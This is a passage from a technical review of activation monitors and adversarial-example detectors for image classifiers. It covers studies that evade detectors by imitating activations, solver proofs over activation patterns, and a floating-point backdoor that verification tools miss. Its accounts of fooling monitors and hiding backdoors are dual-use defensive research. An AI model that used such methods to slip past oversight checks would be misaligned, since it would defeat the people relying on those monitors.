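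One of these detectors, Odds, adds noise to an image and checks how the class scores respond. Standard attacks produce images that are either too sensitive to noise or not sensitive enough. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered an image so that its class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, as in Sabour and colleagues' imitation attack. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, this attack reduced accuracy to 17%, and to 0% when they also accounted for the detector's randomness.

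Another defense has a separate detector for each class and uses only the one for the predicted class, much as a per-class monitor does. Its inventors had tested it with an attack that tried to fool all the detectors at once, which is harder than necessary because only one detector's output is used. When the researchers targeted only that detector and chose the easiest wrong class for each image, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

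No single attack worked on all thirteen defenses, so surviving an attack designed for another detector is only weak evidence that a monitor is robust. The following year, *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) described attacks that reduced four more detection defenses to 0% accuracy without being detected.

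### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

These failures might only mean that nobody has found the right detector yet. Tramèr proved a theorem that makes an easy solution unlikely. Suppose a network and its detector are together robust on an image x up to a distance ε, so they get x right and accept no wrong answer within ε. It is then possible to build a classifier that never rejects and gives the right answer everywhere within ε/2 of x. Given a possibly altered input x̂, the classifier works as follows:

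1. If the detector accepts x̂, return the network's label for it.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search for any accepted input within ε/2 of x̂ and return the label of that input.

This works for any x̂ within ε/2 of x. The search always finds an input, because x itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x, and within that distance the detector accepts only correct answers. The same reasoning appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

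The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust up to ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust up to ε if it rejects every input that has a differently classified neighbor within ε/2. Detection therefore doubles the robust distance, which is a much smaller advantage than many detectors appeared to have.

Tramèr used the theorem to check the results reported for 14 published detectors. For each one, he subtracted the network's error rate, the false alarm rate and the miss rate from 100% to get a lower bound on the robust accuracy implied by the published figures. He then compared this bound with the robust accuracy of the best classifiers at half the budget. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published figures implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The table gives three of the comparisons, all on CIFAR-10 with budgets measured in the maximum norm.

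| Detector | Budget | Robust accuracy implied by the detector's results | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Odds | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

Tramèr's main explanation is that most inventors had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered all attacks. The check can expose an implausible claim, but a claim that passes may still be false. Odds passed even though Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its accuracy to 0% at the same budget.

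For a deep network, the search in step 2 is an intractable optimization problem, so nobody could run the theorem's classifier in practice. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an efficient detector for a task that has no efficient robust classifier. Tramèr thinks detectors are unlikely to benefit from this possibility, because a lack of data seems to limit today's robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, and the construction needs no data beyond what the detector already used. That argument rests on experience with current methods and could be wrong.

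Results for defenses with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem's prediction. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in the comparison had a robust accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

### Searching with a solver instead of an attack

Carlini and Wagner, like Tramèr and colleagues, relied on designing a good attack for each detector. A solver doesn't need one, because it either finds an undetected adversarial input or proves that none exists. Joosse's master's thesis, *Evaluating Adversarial Attack Detectors using Formal Verification Methods* (2021), used a solver to measure detectors independently of any attack.

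The classifier was a small MNIST network with one hidden layer of 32 neurons. Carlini and Wagner had found that the border pixels of MNIST images are almost always exactly zero, so a detector can recognize altered digits by their slightly gray borders, a clue that doesn't exist in photographs. Joosse therefore added random noise of up to 0.2 to every pixel. The network classified 95.7% of the noisy test images correctly.

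Joosse trained three types of detector on images altered by FGSM with a budget of 0.1: a linear detector (which compares a weighted sum with a threshold), a network with 10 hidden neurons, and a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. Each type had three versions, which took as input the image, the classifier's hidden layer or the classifier's output, for a total of nine set-ups. For each of 200 test images, the solver then searched for an input that the classifier would mislabel and the detector would miss, changing no pixel by more than 0.002.

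The largest detector, reading the input image, scored 0.9999 on a conventional test set of 9,540 altered images and their originals. It missed two attacks and raised no false alarms. The solver nevertheless found an undetected adversarial neighbor for all 200 images. The network with 10 hidden neurons also had a perfect failure rate when it read the input image. These two detectors look at pixels rather than activations, so their results don't apply directly to activation monitors. The results for the detectors that read the hidden layer are more relevant:

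| Detector reading the hidden layer | Test accuracy | FGSM images missed | Ordinary images flagged | Images with an undetected adversarial neighbor, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.6992 | 34% | 26% | 116 |
| Network, 10 hidden neurons | 0.9456 | 6% | 4% | 193 |
| Network, two layers of 32 | 0.9785 | 2% | 2% | 196 |

The detector that did worst on the test set left the fewest images with an undetected adversarial neighbor. Across all nine set-ups, detectors that missed more FGSM images tended to leave fewer images exposed in this way (correlation −0.804). Joosse concludes that the better-scoring detectors had specialized in FGSM at the expense of other adversarial inputs. A simpler explanation that also fits the table is that the linear detector flagged far more inputs of every kind, including a quarter of the ordinary images. Nine set-ups are too few to tell the two explanations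 apart.

Part of the problem lay in the classifier. If all 200 images have a misclassified neighbor within 0.002, the network is extremely fragile with any detector. Joosse drew the images at random from the test set, so a few were probably misclassified to begin with. An attacker might also struggle to use these inputs, because a change of 0.002 is about half the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image and an ordinary image file could not store them exactly.

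For the remaining 84 images, the solver also proved that the linear detector flags every wrong answer within 0.002, which no attack can prove. Every search finished within a minute, but the network was tiny, and Joosse kept the budget small partly because search time rose quickly with larger budgets.

### A detector trained against its own attackers

If detectors fail because their designers trained them on the wrong attacks, training them on attacks designed to evade them might help. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested this in *Learning to Verify* (November 2026). They left the classifier unchanged and trained a copy of it, the verifier, to recover the true label from images designed to fool both networks. At runtime, the system rejects the classifier's answer if the verifier gives that class too low a probability. A separate threshold for each class keeps false alarms at about 5%.

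They compared the verifier with several existing kinds of detector and attacked each one using its own alarm score, with a budget of 8/255. Two of the existing detectors read activations. One is a version of the Mahalanobis detector, and the other is a logistic detector, which turns a weighted sum of activations into a probability that the input is adversarial. The table shows the share of successful adversarial inputs that each detector accepted on CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and STL-10 (another set of photographs).

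| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-based logistic | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |

A stricter threshold would not have made the two activation-based detectors effective. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector rated a randomly chosen adversarial input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary image less than 1% of the time. The attack had made adversarial inputs look more typical than ordinary images, so any threshold that caught them would also have flagged nearly all ordinary images.

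The verifier did much better, but it still accepted more than half of the attacks. That share probably understates the danger, because the test spread its images evenly over the target classes, while an attacker who only needs any wrong answer could choose the easiest class for each image. The result passes Tramèr's check, because the CIFAR-10 figures imply a robust accuracy of roughly 30% at 8/255, well below the 79% that a classifier had already reached at half that perturbation size.

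Nearly all of the improvement comes from training on detector-aware attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left out this training in a test on CIFAR-10, the verifier accepted 99.8% of attacks instead of 53.8%, so the second network alone gave almost no protection.

The protection also depended on the kind of change. The researchers had trained the verifier only on changes limited in the maximum norm. Against an attack with an L2 budget of 3.0, it accepted 95.6% of the adversarial inputs on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, but only 37.6% on STL-10. The size of the budget may explain part of this. Changing all 3,072 color values in a 32 by 32 pixel image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only about 1.7, so the L2 attack on CIFAR-10 and SVHN allowed considerably larger changes overall. For STL-10 images at their original 96 by 96 pixels, the same calculation gives about 5.2, so a budget of 3.0 would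 be comparatively tight.

The study's activation signatures record the typical value and spread of up to 256 selected activations for each class. The researchers used them only during training, not at runtime. They used the signatures to make adversarial images produce activations like those of the target class, hoping that these harder examples would produce a better verifier, but detection got slightly worse. On CIFAR-10, the verifier accepted 57.2% of attacks with signature guidance and 51.1% without it. The signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on ordinary images.

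An earlier study by the same researchers, *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), seems to point the other way. It trained a detector on activations from four stages of a network, using only attacks on the classifier. Under four detector-aware attacks, the detector still rated an adversarial input as more suspicious than an ordinary one about 88% of the time on average. But all four attacks gave equal, fixed weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector. The figure was also lower for the single-step attack, at about 84%, than for the others, which took 20 to 100 steps, even though a longer search should be able to evade a detector at least as well as a single step. The longer attacks probably kept increasing the classifier's error after it had already failed, so a better-balanced attack might lower the figure considerably further.

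### How far the results carry over to boxes and patterns

None of these studies tested a monitor that stores boxes or on/off patterns. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar came closest with their combined attack on a box monitor, but they did not establish how many of the accepted answers were still wrong.

Tramèr's theorem applies to box monitors because it holds however the detector makes its decisions. If a box monitor flagged every wrong answer within ε and raised few false alarms, it would imply a classifier robust up to ε/2, built from only an ordinary network and a record of its activations on ordinary images. Researchers have worked for years on special training methods to get robust classifiers, so it would be very surprising if adding a list of intervals to an ordinary network were enough.

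The results on distance-based detectors apply less directly to box monitors, because a box limits each neuron separately. In a layer of 40 neurons, an activation vector can have an average Mahalanobis distance even if one neuron is more than six standard deviations from its mean, provided the other 39 are exactly at theirs. A box would probably flag that vector. But a box is more lenient in other ways. It accepts any vector inside it, even one in a corner with no training data nearby, which kernel density estimation would flag. The near-total failure of the Mahalanobis detector therefore suggests that box monitors may also be vulnerable, but it doesn't show how often they would fail.

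A pattern monitor's verdict changes only when a neuron switches on or off, so an attacker's gradient-based search gets no signal in between. SafetyNet, a detector that Joosse describes, has this property. It compares a late layer's activations with thresholds to turn them into codes, and with a single threshold at zero, the code is an activation pattern. Its inventors found it harder to defeat with standard gradient attacks than Metzen and colleagues' detector.

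When a pattern monitor resists a gradient attack, that may reflect the difficulty of finding adversarial inputs more than a shortage of them. One of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues examined sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero, so its predictions, like a pattern monitor's output, jump after tiny changes to the input. The defended network's accuracy under attack had been 50.0%, but an attack that accounted for the jumps reduced it to 0.16%. A pattern monitor that resists a gradient attack therefore still needs to be tested with a method that doesn't depend on gradients.

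Joosse's approach would suit both kinds of monitor. Solvers for ReLU networks already track which neurons are on, and proofs restricted to one pattern use that information. A box is also simpler to encode than a second network.

The verifier improved by training on attacks against itself. A standard box or pattern monitor cannot be trained this way because it has no weights and only stores a record of the network's activations on ordinary data. Engineers would have to retrain the network instead.

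Keeping the record secret would not help much either. If the monitor has one box per class, an attacker with the network and any part of its training data can build a smaller box that lies inside the monitor's own. Any input that fits the smaller box also passes the monitor.

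## What can be proved about the inputs a pattern accepts

The monitors described so far accept the patterns that the training data produced, but nobody checks which other inputs produce those patterns. Researchers in formal verification instead choose a pattern and use a solver to try to prove that the network makes the same prediction for every input that produces it. A successful proof covers every input with that pattern, including those nobody has collected and any that an attacker might construct.

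Geng and colleagues took up this idea in 2022 because the usual proofs cover so few inputs. Each proof shows that the network's answer stays the same for every input within a perturbation budget of one known image. The largest MNIST budget in the 2021 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verification programs, was 0.05. Any two MNIST images of the same digit differ by considerably more than that, so a proof around a training image doesn't cover any test image. Larger budgets don't solve this. For one image of a 1, the closest training image is about 0.53 away, but an adversarial input is only 0.2 away, so no solver could extend the proof that far.

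### From training images to a pattern

A class's pattern specifies a neuron's state only if at least a fraction δ of the class's training images share that state. Lowering δ therefore adds neurons to the pattern and makes it stricter. Geng and colleagues apply this rule to every hidden layer, whereas most monitors read only one.

The paper's formal definition requires at least a fraction δ of the class's images to follow the whole pattern. The rule only approximates this requirement because it treats each neuron separately. If each of a hundred neurons deviated on a different 1% of the images, no image would follow the whole pattern. In practice, the deviations cluster in the same images, but the fraction that follows the pattern can still be well below δ.

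### Three properties a solver can check

Write F_i(x) for the network's score for class i and P_i for that class's pattern. Geng and colleagues ask the solver to prove three properties:

- **Robustness over the whole pattern:** for every input x that follows P_i and every other class j, F_i(x) > F_j(x).
- **Robustness within the pattern and a budget:** the same inequality holds for every input that follows P_i and lies within ε of a known image of class i.
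- **No overlap:** no input follows the patterns of two classes.

If two classes' patterns are both robust as a whole, they can't overlap, because an input in both would need F_i(x) > F_j(x) and F_j(x) > F_i(x). However, patterns that don't overlap aren't necessarily robust. Overlap can sometimes be ruled out without a solver, because no input can match both patterns if a neuron is on in one and off in the other.

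The Marabou solver extends a standard method for linear programming to ReLU networks. Each neuron whose state is unknown can double the number of cases the solver must consider, but a neuron that the pattern fixes adds only linear conditions. In a network with 1,024 hidden neurons, the pattern for 0 with δ = 0.99 fixes 751, which leaves 273 for the solver to split into cases.

These properties concern the network's answer, not the input's true class. If every input that follows the pattern for 1 gets the answer "1", so does an altered 7 that follows it. The proof remains valid, and a per-class monitor accepts the misclassified 7. The table shows how several possible proofs apply to a 7 that an attacker has altered, within a budget ε, so that the network answers "1".

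| What the solver has proved | What follows for the altered 7 | Must the monitor flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every input that follows the pattern for 7 gets the answer "7" | It doesn't follow the pattern for 7 | No |
| Every input that follows the pattern for 1 gets the answer "1" | Nothing | No |
| No input follows both patterns | It follows at most one of them | No |
| No input within ε of the original 7 follows the pattern for 1 | It doesn't follow the pattern for 1 | Yes |

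The proof in the last row would protect a monitored system near that image, but it isn't one of the three properties. A solver could attempt it with the same kind of constraints, using one query for each wrong class. Engineers could run these queries only for images they already have, not for images the system will receive later.

In one of the paper's illustrations, a test image labeled 7 matches the verified pattern for 1, although the paper's count of test images lists only 1s under that pattern. Geng and colleagues blame the label because the image is also ambiguous to people. But the proof covers only the network's answer, so we can't use it to tell a wrong label from a successful attack.

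### What the solver found on MNIST

The MNIST experiments used two networks from the competition, one with four layers of 256 neurons and one with six. The researchers began with a single image of a 1 and a budget of 0.2. Without a pattern, the solver found inputs that the network misclassified as three other digits. With the δ = 1.0 pattern, the solver could rule out only two of the nine wrong digits, but with the δ = 0.99 pattern it ruled out all nine. It then removed the budget and proved that the network classifies every input that follows the δ = 0.99 pattern as a 1.

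They also tested seven images for which the competition's solvers had already found adversarial inputs. All the wrong answers in the table come from inputs that follow the pattern of the image's true class.

| True class | δ = 1.0, budget 0.05 | δ = 0.99, budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | proved safe | proved safe |
| 1 | mistaken for 8 | proved safe |
| 0 | mistaken for 7 | proved safe |
| 7 | mistaken for 0 and 8 | proved safe |
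| 9 | mistaken for 6 and 8 | mistaken for 4 |
| 1 | mistaken for 2, 7, 8 and 9 | proved safe |
| 9 (six-layer network) | no result in time | proved safe |

Five of the seven images therefore had a misclassified neighbor inside the looser pattern, even though that pattern contains only neurons that were in the same state for all of the thousands of training images of the digit.

The solver proved much more with the stricter pattern. It proved all seven images safe at a budget of 0.05 and six of them at 0.3. For the six-layer network, it had run out of time on all nine wrong answers with the looser pattern, but with the stricter one it excluded all nine at a budget six times as large. The patterns for different digits, some of which had overlapped with δ = 1.0, no longer overlapped with δ = 0.99.

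The one failure among the seven images, a 9, shows that the pattern for 9 isn't robust as a whole, because a neighbor of that image follows the pattern but the network classifies it as a 4. Geng and colleagues report a proof over the whole pattern only for the digit 1. Seven images, though difficult ones, are too few to estimate how often proofs near an image would succeed.

### The price in coverage

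Adding a neuron to a pattern can only remove inputs from it. This makes the proof easier, but fewer ordinary images then follow the pattern. The totals below come from the paper's counts for each digit in the MNIST test set of 10,000 images.

| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
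| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

Of the 1,135 MNIST test images of the digit 1, 959 (84%) follow that digit's pattern with δ = 0.99. The paper's abstract reports 84% as the coverage for all of MNIST, but the share over all ten digits is about 78%. The researchers report a whole-pattern proof only for the digit 1, so that proof applies to 959 of the 10,000 test images.

A monitor that used the patterns with δ = 0.99 would flag about 22% of ordinary digits, and most of those flags would be false alarms if the network were reasonably accurate. The 22% rate is nearly three times the rate at which the first pattern monitor flagged MNIST images when it accepted only exact matches. The proof doesn't cover images outside the pattern, but the network may still classify them correctly.

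CIFAR-10 was harder. No pattern existed with δ = 1.0, so the researchers used stricter ones. They again chose seven images with known adversarial neighbors. Following the competition's rules, they asked the solver to exclude one particular wrong class for each image rather than all nine.

| Budget | Proved with δ = 0.99 | Proved with δ = 0.95 | Proved with δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
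| 0.024 | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 0.12 | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

Two of the four proofs at a budget of 0.024 follow from the proofs at 0.12, although the solver timed out on them directly. At the largest budget, the strictest pattern protected each of three images against one wrong answer. The paper's coverage table is for MNIST only. At a δ of 0.90, fewer than 8% of the test images fell inside their own digit's pattern.

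### Removing neurons the proof does not need

Many neurons in a strict pattern may contribute nothing to the proof, while still excluding ordinary images. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues remove them with a method that works as follows:

1. Start with a strict pattern and confirm that the solver can prove it.
2. Drop one neuron from the pattern and ask the solver again.
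3. Leave the neuron out if the proof still succeeds, and put it back otherwise.
4. Continue until every neuron has had its turn.

One pass through the neurons is enough, because if the proof fails without a certain neuron, it will also fail after more are removed, since a looser pattern still accepts the same counterexample. The resulting pattern is minimal, meaning that the proof fails if any remaining neuron is removed. However, the researchers also kept a neuron whenever the solver took more than five minutes, so some patterns might be loosened further.

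| Digit | Neurons before | Neurons after | Test images covered before | Test images covered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% |

This took more than 700 solver calls per digit. A faster version that drops random groups of neurons at once needed 25 to 33 calls, and the patterns it found covered about 93% of the test images.

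If these proofs covered whole patterns, they would nearly eliminate the trade-off between proof and coverage. However, the paper accepts a pattern if either robustness property holds, and it doesn't say which one the solver proved on MNIST. A proof limited to a budget applies only to inputs near a reference image, and hardly any test images are that near. If the solver proved only that property, 98% of the test images might follow the pattern without the proof covering any of them.

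For the digit 9, the proof can't have covered the whole pattern if the starting pattern was the one from 2022. The input that the four-layer network misclassified as a 4 already followed the strict pattern for 9, and removing neurons from the pattern can't exclude that input. The paper's appendix nevertheless lists a minimal pattern for 9 in the same network, with figures identical to those for 4. Most of the other appendix entries also repeat the results for 0, 1 or 4. The starting coverage of 70% for the digit 1 is also puzzling, since the earlier paper found 84% with the same δ. The results for the three digits in the table look promising, but what the solver proved needs a clearer explanation.

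The method also fails on large networks. For VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet, the researchers considered only two late layers with 8,192 neurons in total, and verification was still impossible, so they estimated the important neurons from adversarial images. They counted a neuron as potentially important if an adversarial image put it in the opposite state from the one in the pattern.

A further test used PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack to generate 100 adversarial images from each of a selection of ordinary ones, and the patterns rejected all of them. This is much weaker evidence than a proof, because both attacks were fixed and the patterns also rejected about 60% of ordinary training images. The test also appears to compare each altered image with the pattern of its original class, which isn't available to a monitor in operation.

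### Proofs about a single layer

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that is closer to an ordinary monitor because its rules concern one layer. The tool trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from that layer's activations. Each path through the tree becomes a rule, such as "these neurons on, those off", and the solver tries to prove the rule with the most supporting training images. To make the proof easier, the tool limits every pixel and every neuron in the layer to the range seen in those images. The limits on the layer form a box similar to the one a box monitor stores.

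In 15 seconds, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 that covers 78% of the 5s in the test data. But the layer has only ten neurons, which are evidently the scores for the ten digits. If they are in digit order, the rule requires a score above 2,202.6 for 5 and sets upper limits below that for every other digit except 9. The rule itself then ensures that 5 outscores eight of the other nine digits, so the solver only has to check the comparison with 9.

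A rule on the preceding 32-neuron layer was a more serious test. In 20 minutes, the solver excluded six wrong answers for the digit 2 and ran out of time on the other three. The rule covered only 18% of the 2s in the test data.

When a proof fails, the tool tries a smaller region. It first fixes the layer's activations to those of one training image. If the proof still fails, it also fixes the pixels to those of that image. This last proof always succeeds because the region contains only one image, so a successful proof is informative only if the size of its region is known.

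*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses activation patterns to explain a Transformer's answers through approximate rules, without solver proofs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) discusses pattern proofs as related work, but its own guarantees are about circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce the network's behavior. Neither paper gives a whole-pattern proof for a larger image classifier.

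### A proof that the monitor will not warn

Cheng uses "provably robust" in almost the opposite sense. The proof guarantees that the monitor never warns about an input within Δ of a training input, whatever the network outputs.

Let r be the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify a given training image. If r is larger than Δ, the guarantee covers no adversarial input near that image. If r is at most Δ, at least one adversarial input lies within Δ of the image, and the monitor provably accepts every such input.

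Engineers could avoid this by first proving that the network correctly classifies everything within Δ of every training image, then choosing the monitor's Δ based on that proof. For fragile networks, Δ would have to be very small. In Joosse's solver search, all 200 test images had a misclassified neighbor within 0.002.

Cheng's monitor keeps one record for the entire training set, which makes the guarantee broader than necessary. With a separate record for each class, if the network assigned an altered image of class A to B, the monitor would compare the image with the record for B. The guarantee would then apply only if the image were also within Δ of a training image of B. Correctly classified images close to the training data of their own class would still raise no false alarm.

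Separate records don't always help, though. In the two-input network from earlier, increasing both values of (0.3, 0) by 0.02 gives (0.32, 0.02). This raises s from 0.3 to 0.52, and the network misclassifies the input as B. A single record for both classes accepts the error even with no margin, since the training data covers s from 0.1 to 0.9. A separate box for B with no margin begins at 0.7 and flags the error, but adding Cheng's margin for Δ = 0.02 moves the start of the box to 0.48, so it accepts the error too. The margin extends the box across the boundary between the classes because training inputs of B are as close to that boundary as those of A.

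The guarantee becomes riskier if Δ limits changes at a hidden layer instead of the input. The monitor then accepts any image whose activations at that layer are within Δ of a training image's, however different the two images look. Sabour and colleagues designed their imitation attack to produce this kind of match. If an attacker matches every neuron in the layer this closely, Cheng's proof guarantees that the monitor will accept the image. Keeping separate records for each class wouldn't prevent this, since the imitated image can belong to the class that the network predicts for the attacker's image.

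### Exact arithmetic and deployed networks

A proof about a network usually treats its weights and activations as exact real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when the computer works from left to right, because it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. In double precision, the result is 1.

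Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this difference to attack verification programs. They inserted neurons that compute such sums into an MNIST network and connected them to a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the network's answers. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another responded to the order of the additions. Its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at once, on the same type of graphics processor and with the same software.

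The researchers then ran ten set-ups of well-known verification programs on 100 images. All ten missed both the precision backdoor and the best-hidden backdoor based on the order of additions. The precision backdoor became active in the eight environments they tried, but the order-based one never did. Marabou wasn't among the programs tested, but the argument applies to any verifier that proves a property of the exact network and ignores the machine that will run it.

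The same problem affects the activation pattern. For the same image, a neuron that computes the sum above is off in single precision and on in double precision. Even in a network without a backdoor, rounding could switch a neuron whose weighted sum is very close to zero. An input might then follow a pattern on the deployed machine but not in the solver's calculation, so the monitor would accept an input that the proof doesn't cover.

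These experiments don't measure how often rounding would invalidate a proof about an ordinary network. The attacker had to supply the network and know something about the computer that would run it. But Szász and colleagues cite another group that produced adversarial inputs just by changing the order of operations.

The researchers don't offer a complete solution. If a machine always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier can follow that order and use the same precision and rounding rules. But many systems run calculations in parallel, and the order can vary between runs. A verifier would have to cover every possible order, and the researchers suspect that finding the worst one is computationally intractable. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has bounded rounding errors, as an alternative.

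Verification software can contain mistakes. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, studied programs that certify that no small change to an input can alter a network's answer. They showed that attackers could exploit errors in earlier programs of this kind, some of which relied on approximations that don't guarantee a correct result. They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language that supports machine-checked proofs, and verified it. The replacement works with networks designed for this kind of certification, so it doesn't check activation patterns.

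## Whether an activation monitor can serve as a safety barrier

A safety barrier is a component that a safety argument relies on to stop a fault from becoming harm. Engineers who want an activation monitor to be the barrier against a network's wrong answers have to argue that:

1. dangerous errors come from inputs unlike the training data,
2. such inputs produce unfamiliar activations,
3. the monitor flags unfamiliar activations, and
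4. a flag triggers a fallback that keeps the system safe.

If any of these is false, an error can still cause harm. All four may hold well enough for chance disturbances, such as fog or a dirty lens, but fail against an attacker who chooses the disturbance.

The monitors' designers could fairly reply that they built them to recognize novelty, not to stop attackers, but that doesn't help an engineer whose safety argument has no other barrier against wrong answers on familiar-looking inputs. Dario and colleagues also give monitors a wider role. They class adversarial inputs as errors within the training distribution, and they assign the detection of such errors to monitors that read a network's internal values or its outputs. Their review of earlier work lists these box monitors with the novelty detectors, but their own framework counts box monitors among those that should catch the network's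 errors.

### Errors on inputs that look familiar

Networks make mistakes even on ordinary, undisturbed images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training set often contains images that the trained network gets wrong. Similar images will appear in operation.

Dario and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of how common such errors are. Their network, which detects the runway in images from a landing aircraft, made a mistake on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Two filters checked each image before it reached the network. One compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the intended range for a landing. The other compared the image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) with those of the training images. Together the filters rejected 35% of all images, yet 63% of the images the network got wrong passed both.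 The image statistics are crude, so some of those images may have been unusual in ways the second filter couldn't measure.

Unfamiliar inputs aren't always dangerous either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) criticizes studies that equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". A system may handle an unfamiliar situation well, although its developers can't guarantee that it will.

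An attacker can cause an error without using an unfamiliar input. A perturbation budget keeps the altered image close to an ordinary one, so it resembles the training data about as much as the original did.

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar activations

An unfamiliar object may have the same texture or shape as a familiar one. Hodge and colleagues call this a feature gap, in which the meaning of the image has changed a great deal but the features a network has learned to measure have not.

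The late layers that monitors usually read may also no longer contain the relevant information. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied a network developed by Audi that takes a camera image and computes the next waypoint and orientation for a car. They tried to train a small classifier to detect traffic in the adjacent lanes from the values in a late layer, but it did little better than chance. Their explanation is that a network trained to produce a few numbers drops any information it doesn't need to compute them. A monitor of that layer would probably miss a strange vehicle in the next lane for the same reason. This is harmless if the vehicle doesn't affect where the car should go, but not if it does and the network never learned to take it into account.

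Dario and colleagues tested a box monitor on their runway detector with ordinary images and with five kinds of artificial corruption, each at three strengths. The table covers the ordinary images and four of the corruptions at full strength, with percentages calculated from their results.

| Test images | Images the network got wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
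| Ordinary | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Fog | 29% | 27% | 13% |
| Brightness | 61% | 34% | 25% |
| Blur | 62% | 21% | 40% |
| Random noise | 82% | 6% | 46% |

Across all 15 combinations, the monitor flagged between 6% and 34% of the wrong answers. With strong blur or noise, it flagged right answers more often than wrong ones. This is probably partly because the monitor checks the activations for each runway the network reports, so there may be nothing to check when the network misses the runway. By contrast, the filter for image statistics rejected every image with strong blur or noise, including those the network got right.

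Engineers might want a monitor to guard against chance disturbances like these corruptions, and this one would have been a poor barrier against them. The result comes from one small detector and one version of the box monitor, and the figure can vary greatly. Box monitors caught 77% of errors on average in Guérin and colleagues' classifiers.

Under attack, whether wrong answers come with unfamiliar activations matters more than whether unfamiliar inputs do. Attacks that imitate another image's activations can cause wrong answers with familiar activations. If two inputs of different classes have the same activation vector at the monitored layer, no monitor of that layer can tell them apart.

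The remaining step, that unfamiliar activations raise a flag, is true by definition for a monitor with no tolerance, but adding tolerance deliberately weakens it. Cheng and colleagues loosened their stop-sign monitor until it accepted patterns that differed from a recorded one in three neurons. It then flagged 4.6% of images, down from 33%, and the network had misclassified just over half of the flagged images, up from a tenth. An operator would much prefer the looser monitor, but it also gives an attacker more patterns to aim for.

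### What a flag costs

A flag protects people only if the system can do something safe without the network's answer. According to Hodge and colleagues, the usual options are to call a human operator or switch to a fallback with reduced performance. Cheng and colleagues suggested a milder response for their pattern monitor, in which the part of the car that combines data from several sensors would rely less on the flagged answer.

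The response also has to come in time. In their 2023 tutorial on monitoring perception, Cheng and colleagues consider a car whose perception system processes ten images per second and keeps missing an object ahead. At 30 meters per second, the car covers 3 meters between images. A box monitor takes less than a millisecond, so the check adds almost no delay. But if engineers suppress false alarms by waiting for five flags in a row, the car travels 12 meters between the first flag and the fifth.

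They have good reason to want fewer false alarms. At ten images per second, a 1% false alarm rate means an average of six false alarms a minute. Cheng's best rate on the laboratory track, 0.125%, would still mean about one every 80 seconds. Successive images resemble each other, so the alarms would probably come in bursts, but a car can't make an emergency stop for each burst.

Combining monitors makes this problem worse. With both filters and the box monitor in use, Dario and colleagues' system caught 48% of the network's errors on ordinary images but rejected 41% of all images. The network had got about three quarters of the rejected images right. The researchers conclude that availability, the share of time the system can be used, is still too low for safety-critical systems.

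An attacker can also cause false alarms by pushing valid inputs out of their boxes. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar describe this as denial of service and conclude that the monitor gives attackers another target.

The harm from a forced false alarm depends on the system's fallback. A face recognition system that locks out a legitimate user can ask for a password. A car that brakes hard on a motorway because of a false alarm may cause a collision, and a driver who must take over every few minutes may stop taking the warnings seriously. When the fallback is itself risky, a monitor can create a hazard from an input that the network handled correctly.

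Cheng's margin prevents some forced false alarms, but it also lets more wrong answers through. A fallback that is safe however often it is used would be a better defense, but it may be hard to build. It also must not depend on the camera network whose answer the monitor rejected.

### A proof that covers every accepted input

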